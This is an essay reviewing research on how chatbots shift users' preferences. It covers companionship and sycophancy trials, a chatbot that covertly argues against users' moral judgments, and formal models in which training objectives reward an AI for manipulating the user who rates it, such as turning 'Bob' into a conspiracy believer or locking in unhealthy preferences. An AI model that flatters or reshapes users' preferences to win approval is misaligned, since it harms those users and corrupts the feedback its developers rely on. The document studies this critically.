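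At the end of the month, these people also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher, after adjusting for their initial answers. A separate study suggests that this effect takes repeated use. Its 1,506 participants had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later, and the warmth of the model they had talked to made no significant difference.

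As a further, behavioral test, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the month-long study 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. Within the month-long study, relationship-seeking models did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model too.

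The evidence that wanting grew over the month is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Sadness at the end of the week increased, and more steeply with relationship-seeking models, but mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access for good. People can be sad that something is ending without having wanted it more each week.

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person.

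| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study treats the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would fall in this group. For most people, liking and wanting moved together. The table also records only the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in liking counts as much as a large one. Still, random assignment to a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one put about one more person in every 23 into this group. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the increase was one in 11 compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding model.

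### What Mill's judges would be reporting

Mill's test depends on what experienced judges prefer. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* he argued that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two parts of the same phenomenon, so he didn't expect what people want to differ from what they like. He allowed that people can keep pursuing something out of habit after they have stopped desiring it for its own sake.

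Suppose a man finds his chatbot duller after a month than he did in the first week, but starts looking for a replacement as soon as the study ends. His preference for having an AI companion has grown if "preference" means what he would choose, but weakened if it means what he enjoys. Mill proposed his test as a way of comparing pleasures, so enjoyment is the better reading of "preference" here. The man's search for a replacement is evidence of pleasure only if pleasure drives it, and habit or loneliness could drive it just as well.

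In this trial, liking and wanting diverge less than that example suggests. Relationship-seeking models were still 4 points more engaging at the twentieth session, so people's late enjoyment also favored them, though by much less. An evaluator relying on liking and one relying on wanting would pick the same kind of model but disagree about how much better it is.

People might also want something because it benefits them in ways that ratings of enjoyment miss, as when someone keeps going to a gym he finds dull. Kirk and colleagues looked for such a benefit with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. After a month, people with relationship-seeking models scored almost the same as people with relationship-avoiding ones. People who had discussed emotional topics were slightly worse off emotionally, by 0.06 standard deviations, than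 those who had discussed policy. These results give no reason to think that people wanted companionship more because they had discovered it was good for them, but they also don't show that the relationship-seeking models did harm.

Each of these people had spent the month with only one kind of model, warm or cold, so none was an experienced judge of both in Mill's sense. The question about future companionship recorded what they intended rather than what they later did, and it didn't involve comparing the two kinds.

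A smaller trial did follow people's behavior. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They predicted that Replika would not be more habit-forming than the word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming at the follow-up four weeks later. People may therefore seek out less AI companionship than they say they want.

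Researchers can also take exposure away and apply Elster's test of whether a preference outlasts the option. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, and was still lower two weeks after they got access back. By then they also reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the difference in actual use was not significant among participants who shared their usage records. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the trial is better evidence about a working habit than about attachment to a companion. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, which makes the comparison less certain.

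### Choosing a person or an AI

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Before they had tried either, the researchers recorded this preference, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

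People who chose the AI and got it rated their enjoyment of the conversation about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but didn't find the conversation significantly more enjoyable or empathetic. The researchers had a language model grade the AI's messages, which scored as equally empathetic whether or not the person had asked for an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the messages.

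Afterwards, participants said whom they would want to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

The initial choices suggest that most of the gap between the groups comes from people who talked to a human and then moved toward humans, rather than from the AI winning people over. In the group that talked to the AI, 358 of 529 people (67.7%) had wanted an AI from the start, and that share rose by about 2 points afterwards. In the group that talked to a human, 258 of 415 (62.2%) had initially wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. The before-and-after figures are only a rough guide, because the first question offered "another participant" and the later one "a human stranger".

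One explanation is that people corrected a mistake. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, a large effect (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.91). People who had wanted a human came to rate the AI's support about as highly as those who had wanted an AI rated it at the start. People who talked to a human found their listener 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Expecting a human to be judgmental was one of the best predictors of choosing the AI, so many of them may have moved toward humans because they learned that a stranger would not look down on them. If so, their later choice was better informed.

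The other explanation is that people became attached to whatever they had just tried. Being given a human listener made people more likely to choose a human next time, even though they enjoyed the conversation less than people who had chosen and received the AI. Those who had wanted a human also got less emotional support from their listener than they had expected. The researchers asked about future choices within minutes of the conversation, when it would be easiest to recall.

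The experiments can't show which of these explanations is right, because each person talked with either an AI or a human, not both. Someone who found the AI kinder than she had expected was comparing a real conversation with an imagined one, and might have found a human kinder still. A better test would have everyone talk to both in random order, then ask them to choose between the two immediately and again a few weeks later. The human was also a stranger, so even a well-informed choice wouldn't show whether people prefer AI to their friends.

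### A month of confiding

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. At the start and end, participants selected whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both AI and humans. Across all 981, the share selecting AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share selecting a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

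| Topics | Selected AI, start to end | Selected a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The non-personal group used the same chatbot for a month and hardly changed, so neither the passage of time nor familiarity with ChatGPT explains the shift. The shift required conversations in which people could confide in the chatbot. This fits the idea that they learned something, since people can find out how well an AI responds to confidences only by confiding in it. It also fits the idea that they became attached to the chatbot, because confiding in someone tends to create attachment.

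The fall in the share selecting a human is harder to explain as learning. Participants could add the AI without giving up the human option, and the conversations taught them nothing new about their friends. Participants may have decided that their friends were worse listeners than the AI, and they could be right, but the study could not test this. After dropouts and exclusions, the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who stick with a daily chatbot task for a month may be unusually open to confiding in one.

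### Three weeks of agreement

Part of what people liked about the warm models may have been flattery. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector on a standard measure of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), the score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated flattery by keeping the tone the same and changing only how the AI responded to people's views.

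Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal decisions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People usually said they were more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from the AI. On a seven-point scale, this gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with others. Both effects are small. The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and persisted, but did not keep growing with more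 exposure.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI over the weeks, but less understood over time in the study by Kirk and colleagues. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so it is unclear whether people tire sooner of an AI that befriends them than of one that agrees with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the sycophantic AI because its advice was better, which would have been a reason to trust their later preference more. Its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other two AIs. Its users became no more intellectually humble than people with the neutral AI, and felt no better understood by the people in their lives. Their satisfaction seems to have fallen because the AI came so close to the people they knew in making them feel understood. Perhaps they had learned how pleasant it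 is to be understood without effort, but that doesn't make their friends worse for disagreeing with them about a quarrel.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, without labels and in random order, before choosing one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. These participants come closer to Mill's experienced judges than anyone in the other trials. Under Mill's rule that the majority's verdict is final, the sycophantic AI would count as the best of the three.

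People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity. The vote is good evidence of which conversation people enjoyed but poor evidence of which AI's advice to follow, because each conversation had only three turns and nobody had yet acted on what the AI told them.

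### Exposure without persuasion

A chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing with them, and it is hard to separate this effect from that of ordinary use in a long trial that includes both. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had people discuss moral dilemmas, a charitable donation and whether to stay in the study in weekly tasks designed to measure the AI's influence. Everyone did these tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain the differences between warm and cold models, but they did expose participants to persuasion during the month.

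Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, separated exposure to a chatbot from persuasion by one. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, mostly students, rated how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the person talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

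For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried, without saying so, to move the person's rating. It brought up mitigating factors if the rating was above 5, and harms and neglected duties if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all the acts again. The table gives averages for the 26 who had conversations of every kind.

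| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Arguing for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report that five minutes of one-sided argument from a chatbot changed people's moral judgments. Right after the conversation, the effect sizes were 1.58 for the stricter arguments and 0.74 for the more lenient ones. After two weeks, they were above 2 and about 1. Five minutes of small talk had no effect, although people found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

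People may well have learned something true and relevant from the chatbot, but it selected its points to oppose whatever they had said. If one woman gave the manager a 4 and another gave him a 7, the chatbot would have told the first that he was worse than she thought and the second that he was better. Each would have heard new arguments, but only against her own rating. Their later ratings therefore deserve little extra trust, however long they last.

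The study doesn't fully separate persuasion from reflection, because the small talk was not about the acts. Five minutes of balanced discussion of the acts, or of thinking about them alone, might also have changed people's ratings. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by looking separately at acts with high initial ratings that people had not discussed. These ratings held steady right after the small talk but fell over the next two weeks. The immediate effect of the arguments is therefore well supported, but some of the lasting shift toward leniency may have happened without them.

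### First impressions and later verdicts

Developers usually collect feedback as soon as someone has read an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that this trains models to win immediate approval. The UK trial gives an idea of the size of the problem, since first impressions overstated by about 7 points how much more engaging the relationship-seeking models would be after a month. A developer predicting late engagement with similar models could subtract those points, and the relationship-seeking models would still score higher.

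People saw no difference in helpfulness between the warm and cold models on the first day or the last, so the later judgments would not have corrected the earlier ones. A developer who asked only which model was more helpful would have had no reason to prefer the warm one at either time, and would have learned more by asking a different question than by waiting a month.

Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful than other users did and felt better after them, and their sense of being understood kept growing. Later ratings would therefore not have revealed the problem, and a developer who used third-week ratings instead of first-day ratings might have rewarded flattery even more.

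Late feedback is also biased when each person has used only one system. If a user wants more companionship after a month with a warm AI companion, that wish comes partly from using the companion, and a developer who trained models on it would reward them for creating it. People who have spent time with several systems can compare them better, but the responses of the 500 people who tried all three advisers show that even these users may be reporting which system was the most pleasant.

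The best reason to wait before judging advice is to see its consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* points out that an immediate judgment can mislead when the information needed to evaluate an answer emerges only after someone acts on it. A woman who ended a friendship in the first week because an AI agreed that she should may know by the third week whether she regrets it. If she had only kept talking to the AI, she would know little more about the quality of its advice than on the first day.

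## Which self's preferences a training objective serves

A person's later judgment is harder to trust when the AI can change the person making it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who made the request, would be horrified.

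Trials have shown that a few weeks of using a chatbot can shift people's preferences, so developers can't assume that preferences stay fixed. They have to decide which version of Alice the assistant should serve.

### A model in which the judge can change

In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, an AI acts, the world changes, and a fixed rule scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change too. Their model has five parts:

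- $s$ is the state of the world.
- $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state (her preferences, beliefs and emotions together).
- $a$ is the AI's action.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the action leads to world $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$.

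The last part lets the AI change the person as well as the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the AI tries to maximize its total score.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the standards the person would hold in every cognitive state they could reach. If one policy were best by all those standards, nobody would have to choose which self's preferences to serve.

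### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He rates the two actions very differently in each state:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

His original standards forbid the AI from ever showing him this material, even if he has become a believer, but his new standards require the AI to always show it, even if he has stopped believing. It is therefore unclear which standards the AI should follow.

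It may seem fairest to let Bob rate each step as he is at that moment, and add up the ratings:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time scores each action by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to it, because they count clicks as they happen. Under this objective, showing Bob the first conspiracy theory scores −100, but showing him each later one scores 100 because the system has changed his preferences.

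| Steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Accepting this result because Bob ends up more satisfied assumes that a point from each Bob is worth the same. Pettigrew's weighted sum needs the same assumption. Arguing that the original Bob would have rated the prospect lower if he hated it enough would lead to endless bidding. Over ten steps, he would have to go below −800 to stop the AI, and the believing Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply.

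The real-time total can even favor a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another example from the same paper, someone at first rates inaction 5 and being influenced 0. After the influence, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but over ten steps inaction totals only 50, while influencing her at every step except the last totals 185. The second total is higher because she rates both options higher after the influence.

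A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't protect people from clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it. An AI that looks further ahead may not, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But long horizons are also risky. For a simple class of cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person's average rating would be higher in the long run after the change, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile under the real-time objective, because enough later approval outweighs even a strong initial objection.

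### Serving the initial preference

A developer could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, using $R_{\theta_0}$ for every term in the sum. The AI would then gain nothing by changing Bob, because only the original Bob's ratings count, and they favor doing nothing.

This works only if the AI meets Bob before he becomes a believer. If it learns his preferences afterwards, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to pull him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns what he wants. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even though he would eventually have questioned them. Collecting new feedback every few months may not help, because a person the AI has kept in one state will ask to stay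 in it.

Lock-in can also occur when an assistant does update its picture of the user, but too slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances call for gradually changing values. Each person learns from experience, while a personal assistant pulls her toward its estimate of her values, which is partly out of date. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed $v$, the person closes a fraction $w$ of the gap at each step, the assistant pulls with strength $\alpha$ and it updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. If other people have no influence on her, the model's equations imply that she settles at a distance behind her circumstances of

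$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, she lags three times as far behind as she would without the assistant. She may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The model can't show that later values are better, because it assumes that every situation has a best set of values and that experience moves people toward it. But it does show how an assistant could delay useful learning just by following what a person used to think.

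Serving the initial preference can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and if he becomes a poet he will come to hate it. By his initial standards, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will rate every step of that life −10. The AI's objective ignores Derek's new preferences, but the AI still changes his preferences because becoming a poet makes him stop wanting to be one.

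Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable, and endlessly pushing a man to do something he has come to hate is hard to defend. But Derek's later aversion doesn't clearly show that his ambition was a mistake. If he had expected to enjoy poetry, his misery would be good evidence against the plan. But he had already accepted that he might be unhappy, so he may have learned little from it and simply stopped caring about poetry.

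### Serving the final preference

Final preference is the closest of these objectives to Mill's view. It scores every step, including the earliest, by the standards the person has at the end, on the theory that people's judgments generally improve over time. By then, she has experienced more of the events being judged than she had at the start.

The final objective also gives an AI the most freedom to shape the person who judges it. Under the real-time objective, changing Bob is worthwhile only if later rewards outweigh the original Bob's −100. Under the final objective, his objection doesn't count. If the AI shows him a single conspiracy theory, the Bob who comes to believe it rates that action 100 in retrospect, whereas the original Bob would have rated inaction only 10. The best policy is therefore to change him even when the horizon is a single step.

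The final Bob has been both a skeptic and a believer, so he meets Mill's condition that a judge know both options. But Mill didn't imagine that one of the options would be trying to win the judge's approval. In the model of the two reports, exposure bias could go either way and averaged zero. When training rewards an AI for a favorable final verdict, however, the bias is likely to favor whatever the AI did, so a developer should discount approval more than criticism.

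The final objective gives an odder result for Derek. The best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop pushing him, which apparently lets him recover his old ambition in time to approve of the years he spent writing.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides a weakness can change their opinion before they rate it. The analogy is a bit strained, since it treats each word as a step that may change the raters and assumes that they begin every comparison in the same state. But it explains why training can produce flattery without anyone intending it.

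### The other objectives

The table gives the best policy for each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, assuming Bob starts as his original self and there are many steps.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's standards at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final | By her standards at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
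| Initial | By her standards at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts | By the standards she would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | By her standards at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | By her current standards, one step at a time | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged | By one set of standards chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
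| Unanimous improvement | By whether every version of her prefers it to inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The natural-shifts objective would let Charlie outgrow his unhealthy thinking if he would have done so on his own, but it does not reward the AI for helping him do it sooner. It also fails Derek, who would have remained ambitious without the AI. The constrained objective protects both men by prohibiting any influence on how their preferences develop, but this would also rule out most teaching and therapy.

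A video site might use myopic training to choose each recommendation by how long it expects the whole visit to last. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, a site that repeatedly retrains on the results ends up with the same policy as an AI that plans far ahead.

### Choosing one self as correct

Under the privileged objective, a developer picks one set of standards, $\theta^*$, and scores everything by it. The original Bob's standards seem a sensible choice, but the model provides no basis for choosing them.

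In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

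This is learning, and it would help with Bob too. If the conspiracy theories are false, a Bob who knew more would reject them, however much he enjoys believing them now. It is much less clear what more knowledge would do for Derek, who doesn't seem to be wrong about any fact.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a wiser self should always get its way. He measures how distant an extrapolated wish is by how hard it would be to explain to the present person. Fred would accept the point about the box at once, but might find a wish from his distant future self incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would give such distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now could understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to fill everyone's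 life with cheesecake. This treats an unexplained later preference as a warning, which is sensible because the later self may know something important or may only have changed.

The proposal is far from a training method. Nobody can put a rater into the idealized state and ask her which answer she prefers, and using an AI to predict her reply would raise all the old disputes about ideal advisers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends it only to people extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Privileging a single self can also backfire as the initial objective does. If a developer decides that the ambitious Derek is the real one, the AI will still push him into a life he hates.

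### Changes that every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among selves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach prefers it, or is at least indifferent, to the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ by the standards of $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

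The rule does allow the AI some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor will prefer whichever career they end up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

A similar idea appears in the debate over nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues report, Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could make the person approve of it, and proposed requiring her agreement both before and after the nudge. This stricter test would protect Bob because his original self objects.

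But a single objection, even a poorly reasoned one, is enough to block a change. In the loan example, suppose an assistant could teach the January rater to value answers that mention fees. If she finds the lesson tedious and doesn't yet know why fees matter, her January self can veto it. The same veto that protects her from manipulation can therefore stop her from learning. A more persuasive AI would also face more vetoes, because it could produce more versions of the person and each would have to agree. Doing nothing is always allowed, and Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings it is the only option the rule allows.

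Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot that someone already consults every day. It could mean refusing to answer, answering as it did last month, or never having existed, and the person might rate each of these differently.

### Manipulation or education

Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and the AI can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired.

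Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two actions change her just as they change him. An objective that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot get Diana to be more active without also converting Bob to the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the AI to help Diana and leave Bob alone, although Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her over her objections might be paternalistic.

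The model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true or whether Diana sleeps better after exercise. On the evidential view, these are the kind of facts we should look for. We would also need more information to answer Ammann's question of whether the person directed her own change. But someone must decide which facts to record, and they can't make that decision from a list of ratings.

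### Governing the path of change

Kanwal and Tran propose Constructive Alignment, which sets limits on how an AI may change a person's preferences over time. They treat preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, and they keep track of the person's beliefs separately. The AI would try to increase its best estimate of her well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

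1. **Inner coherence.** The layers should not come into too much conflict, as when long hours worked to support a family leave no time for it.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not look back at the end and reject what happened.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from the path they would have taken under some baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** The factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
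5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint is the clearest improvement on Carroll and colleagues' model, which merges beliefs and preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob increases his errors and violates the constraint. Nudging Diana needn't give her any false beliefs, so Kanwal and Tran can separate the two cases even though the ratings are identical. But the constraint wouldn't rule out a change that involves no factual error, such as a rater's growing fondness for padded answers.

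Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because the person who looks back is the one the AI has produced. The believing Bob would endorse his conversion. The other constraints would have to stop the AI from exploiting this, and coherence may not help, since a thoroughly converted Bob could have no inner conflict. A strict coherence rule might even do harm, because people often feel torn while they are learning that an old commitment was mistaken, and an AI that prevented this conflict could stop them from learning it.

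Bounded influence could catch a rapid conversion, but the distance a rater's preferences move doesn't show whether they got better or worse. A rater who learns about repayment fees may move as far as one who is worn down by flattery. Much also depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open. They suggest minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some settings, and a human tutor may be the right one in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

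Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and don't test it. For now, developers can use it mainly to decide what to record besides ratings, especially what people believed when they gave those ratings. They can't yet use it to decide how much change to allow. A developer who compares the AI with a human tutor assumes that the change is education, which is the point in dispute in a case like Diana's.

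## Handling drift in feedback collected over months

A developer with a year of feedback has to find out whether any rater's preferences have changed before deciding whether to favor the earlier or later ones. Preference drift is change over time in recorded preferences, whatever its cause. A pooled dataset can drift even if every rater would judge the same pair the same way in December as in January.

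### Drift without a change of mind

The raters may be different people. Suppose 80% of January's labels come from people who like short answers and pick X 90% of the time, and the other 20% come from people who like thorough answers and pick X 20% of the time. X gets 76% of the labels. If the developer hires through another agency in the spring and the proportions reverse, X gets 34% in June, although nobody has changed their mind.

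The developer may also have changed the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave annotators three levels of help and measured how much their labels improved a reward model. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines and a language model's notes on the task, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and leading language models as well. So a developer who gives raters a search engine in April should expect different labels in May. The new labels may well be better, since a rater can now look up whether lenders charge for early repayment, but the improvement comes from the tool and not from months of experience.

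Some kinds of help for annotators can push their labels toward what the developer's model already predicts. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes annotators who compare several responses on a five-level scale. To save them time, the company has its latest reward models rank the responses first. If annotators tend to accept the suggested order, each new reward model will shift the labels that train the next one. A developer could measure this by hiding the suggestions from a random group of annotators.

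Better models can cause drift too, because raters compare their outputs. If long answers were mostly padding in January and contain useful checks by June, raters with fixed standards will pick them more often. For years, laboratories have updated their models with new feedback as they collect it. In 2022 Anthropic described doing this about once a week, for both its preference models and its assistants. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described collecting comparisons in weekly batches, using outputs from the latest versions of the model because a reward model is less accurate on kinds of output it wasn't trained on. Meta also found that raters called a growing share of pairs nearly equal as the models improved. People are least consistent on close calls, so labels can become noisier even if the raters are as careful as before.

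Finally, the facts may change. A rater who preferred the answer "Jacob Zuma" in 2017 was right about who was president of South Africa, and the label went out of date when he left office.

These causes can overlap. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of AI systems that adapt to changing conditions, lists changed instructions, preference drift and changes in how reliable feedback is as separate problems. It also notes that deployed systems often face several kinds of change at once.

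### Giving old judgments less weight

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common alternative to the usual RLHF sequence. It skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, but it also assumes that preferences stay fixed. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Seongho Son and colleagues adapt it to drifting preferences by giving older comparisons less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimizes this loss:

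$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

$$h_i = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}$$

For each comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ is the response the rater preferred and $a_i'$ is the one she rejected. The model in training gives a response with probability $\pi$, and a fixed reference model, usually the same model before this training, gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\tau$ sets the scale. A response's score rises as training makes that response more likely. The preferred response's score minus the rejected one's is $h_i$, which corresponds to $r(A) - r(B)$ in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls as $h_i$ increases.

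The method adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The rater made comparison $i$ at time $t_i$, and $T$ is the present. The newest batch gets a weight of 1, the batch before it gets $\gamma$, the one before that gets $\gamma^2$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, a comparison's weight halves every 13 or 14 steps.

Choosing $\gamma$ involves a trade-off. A high value leaves the model learning from preferences that people no longer hold, while a low value leaves it with too little data. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues derive the rule

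$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

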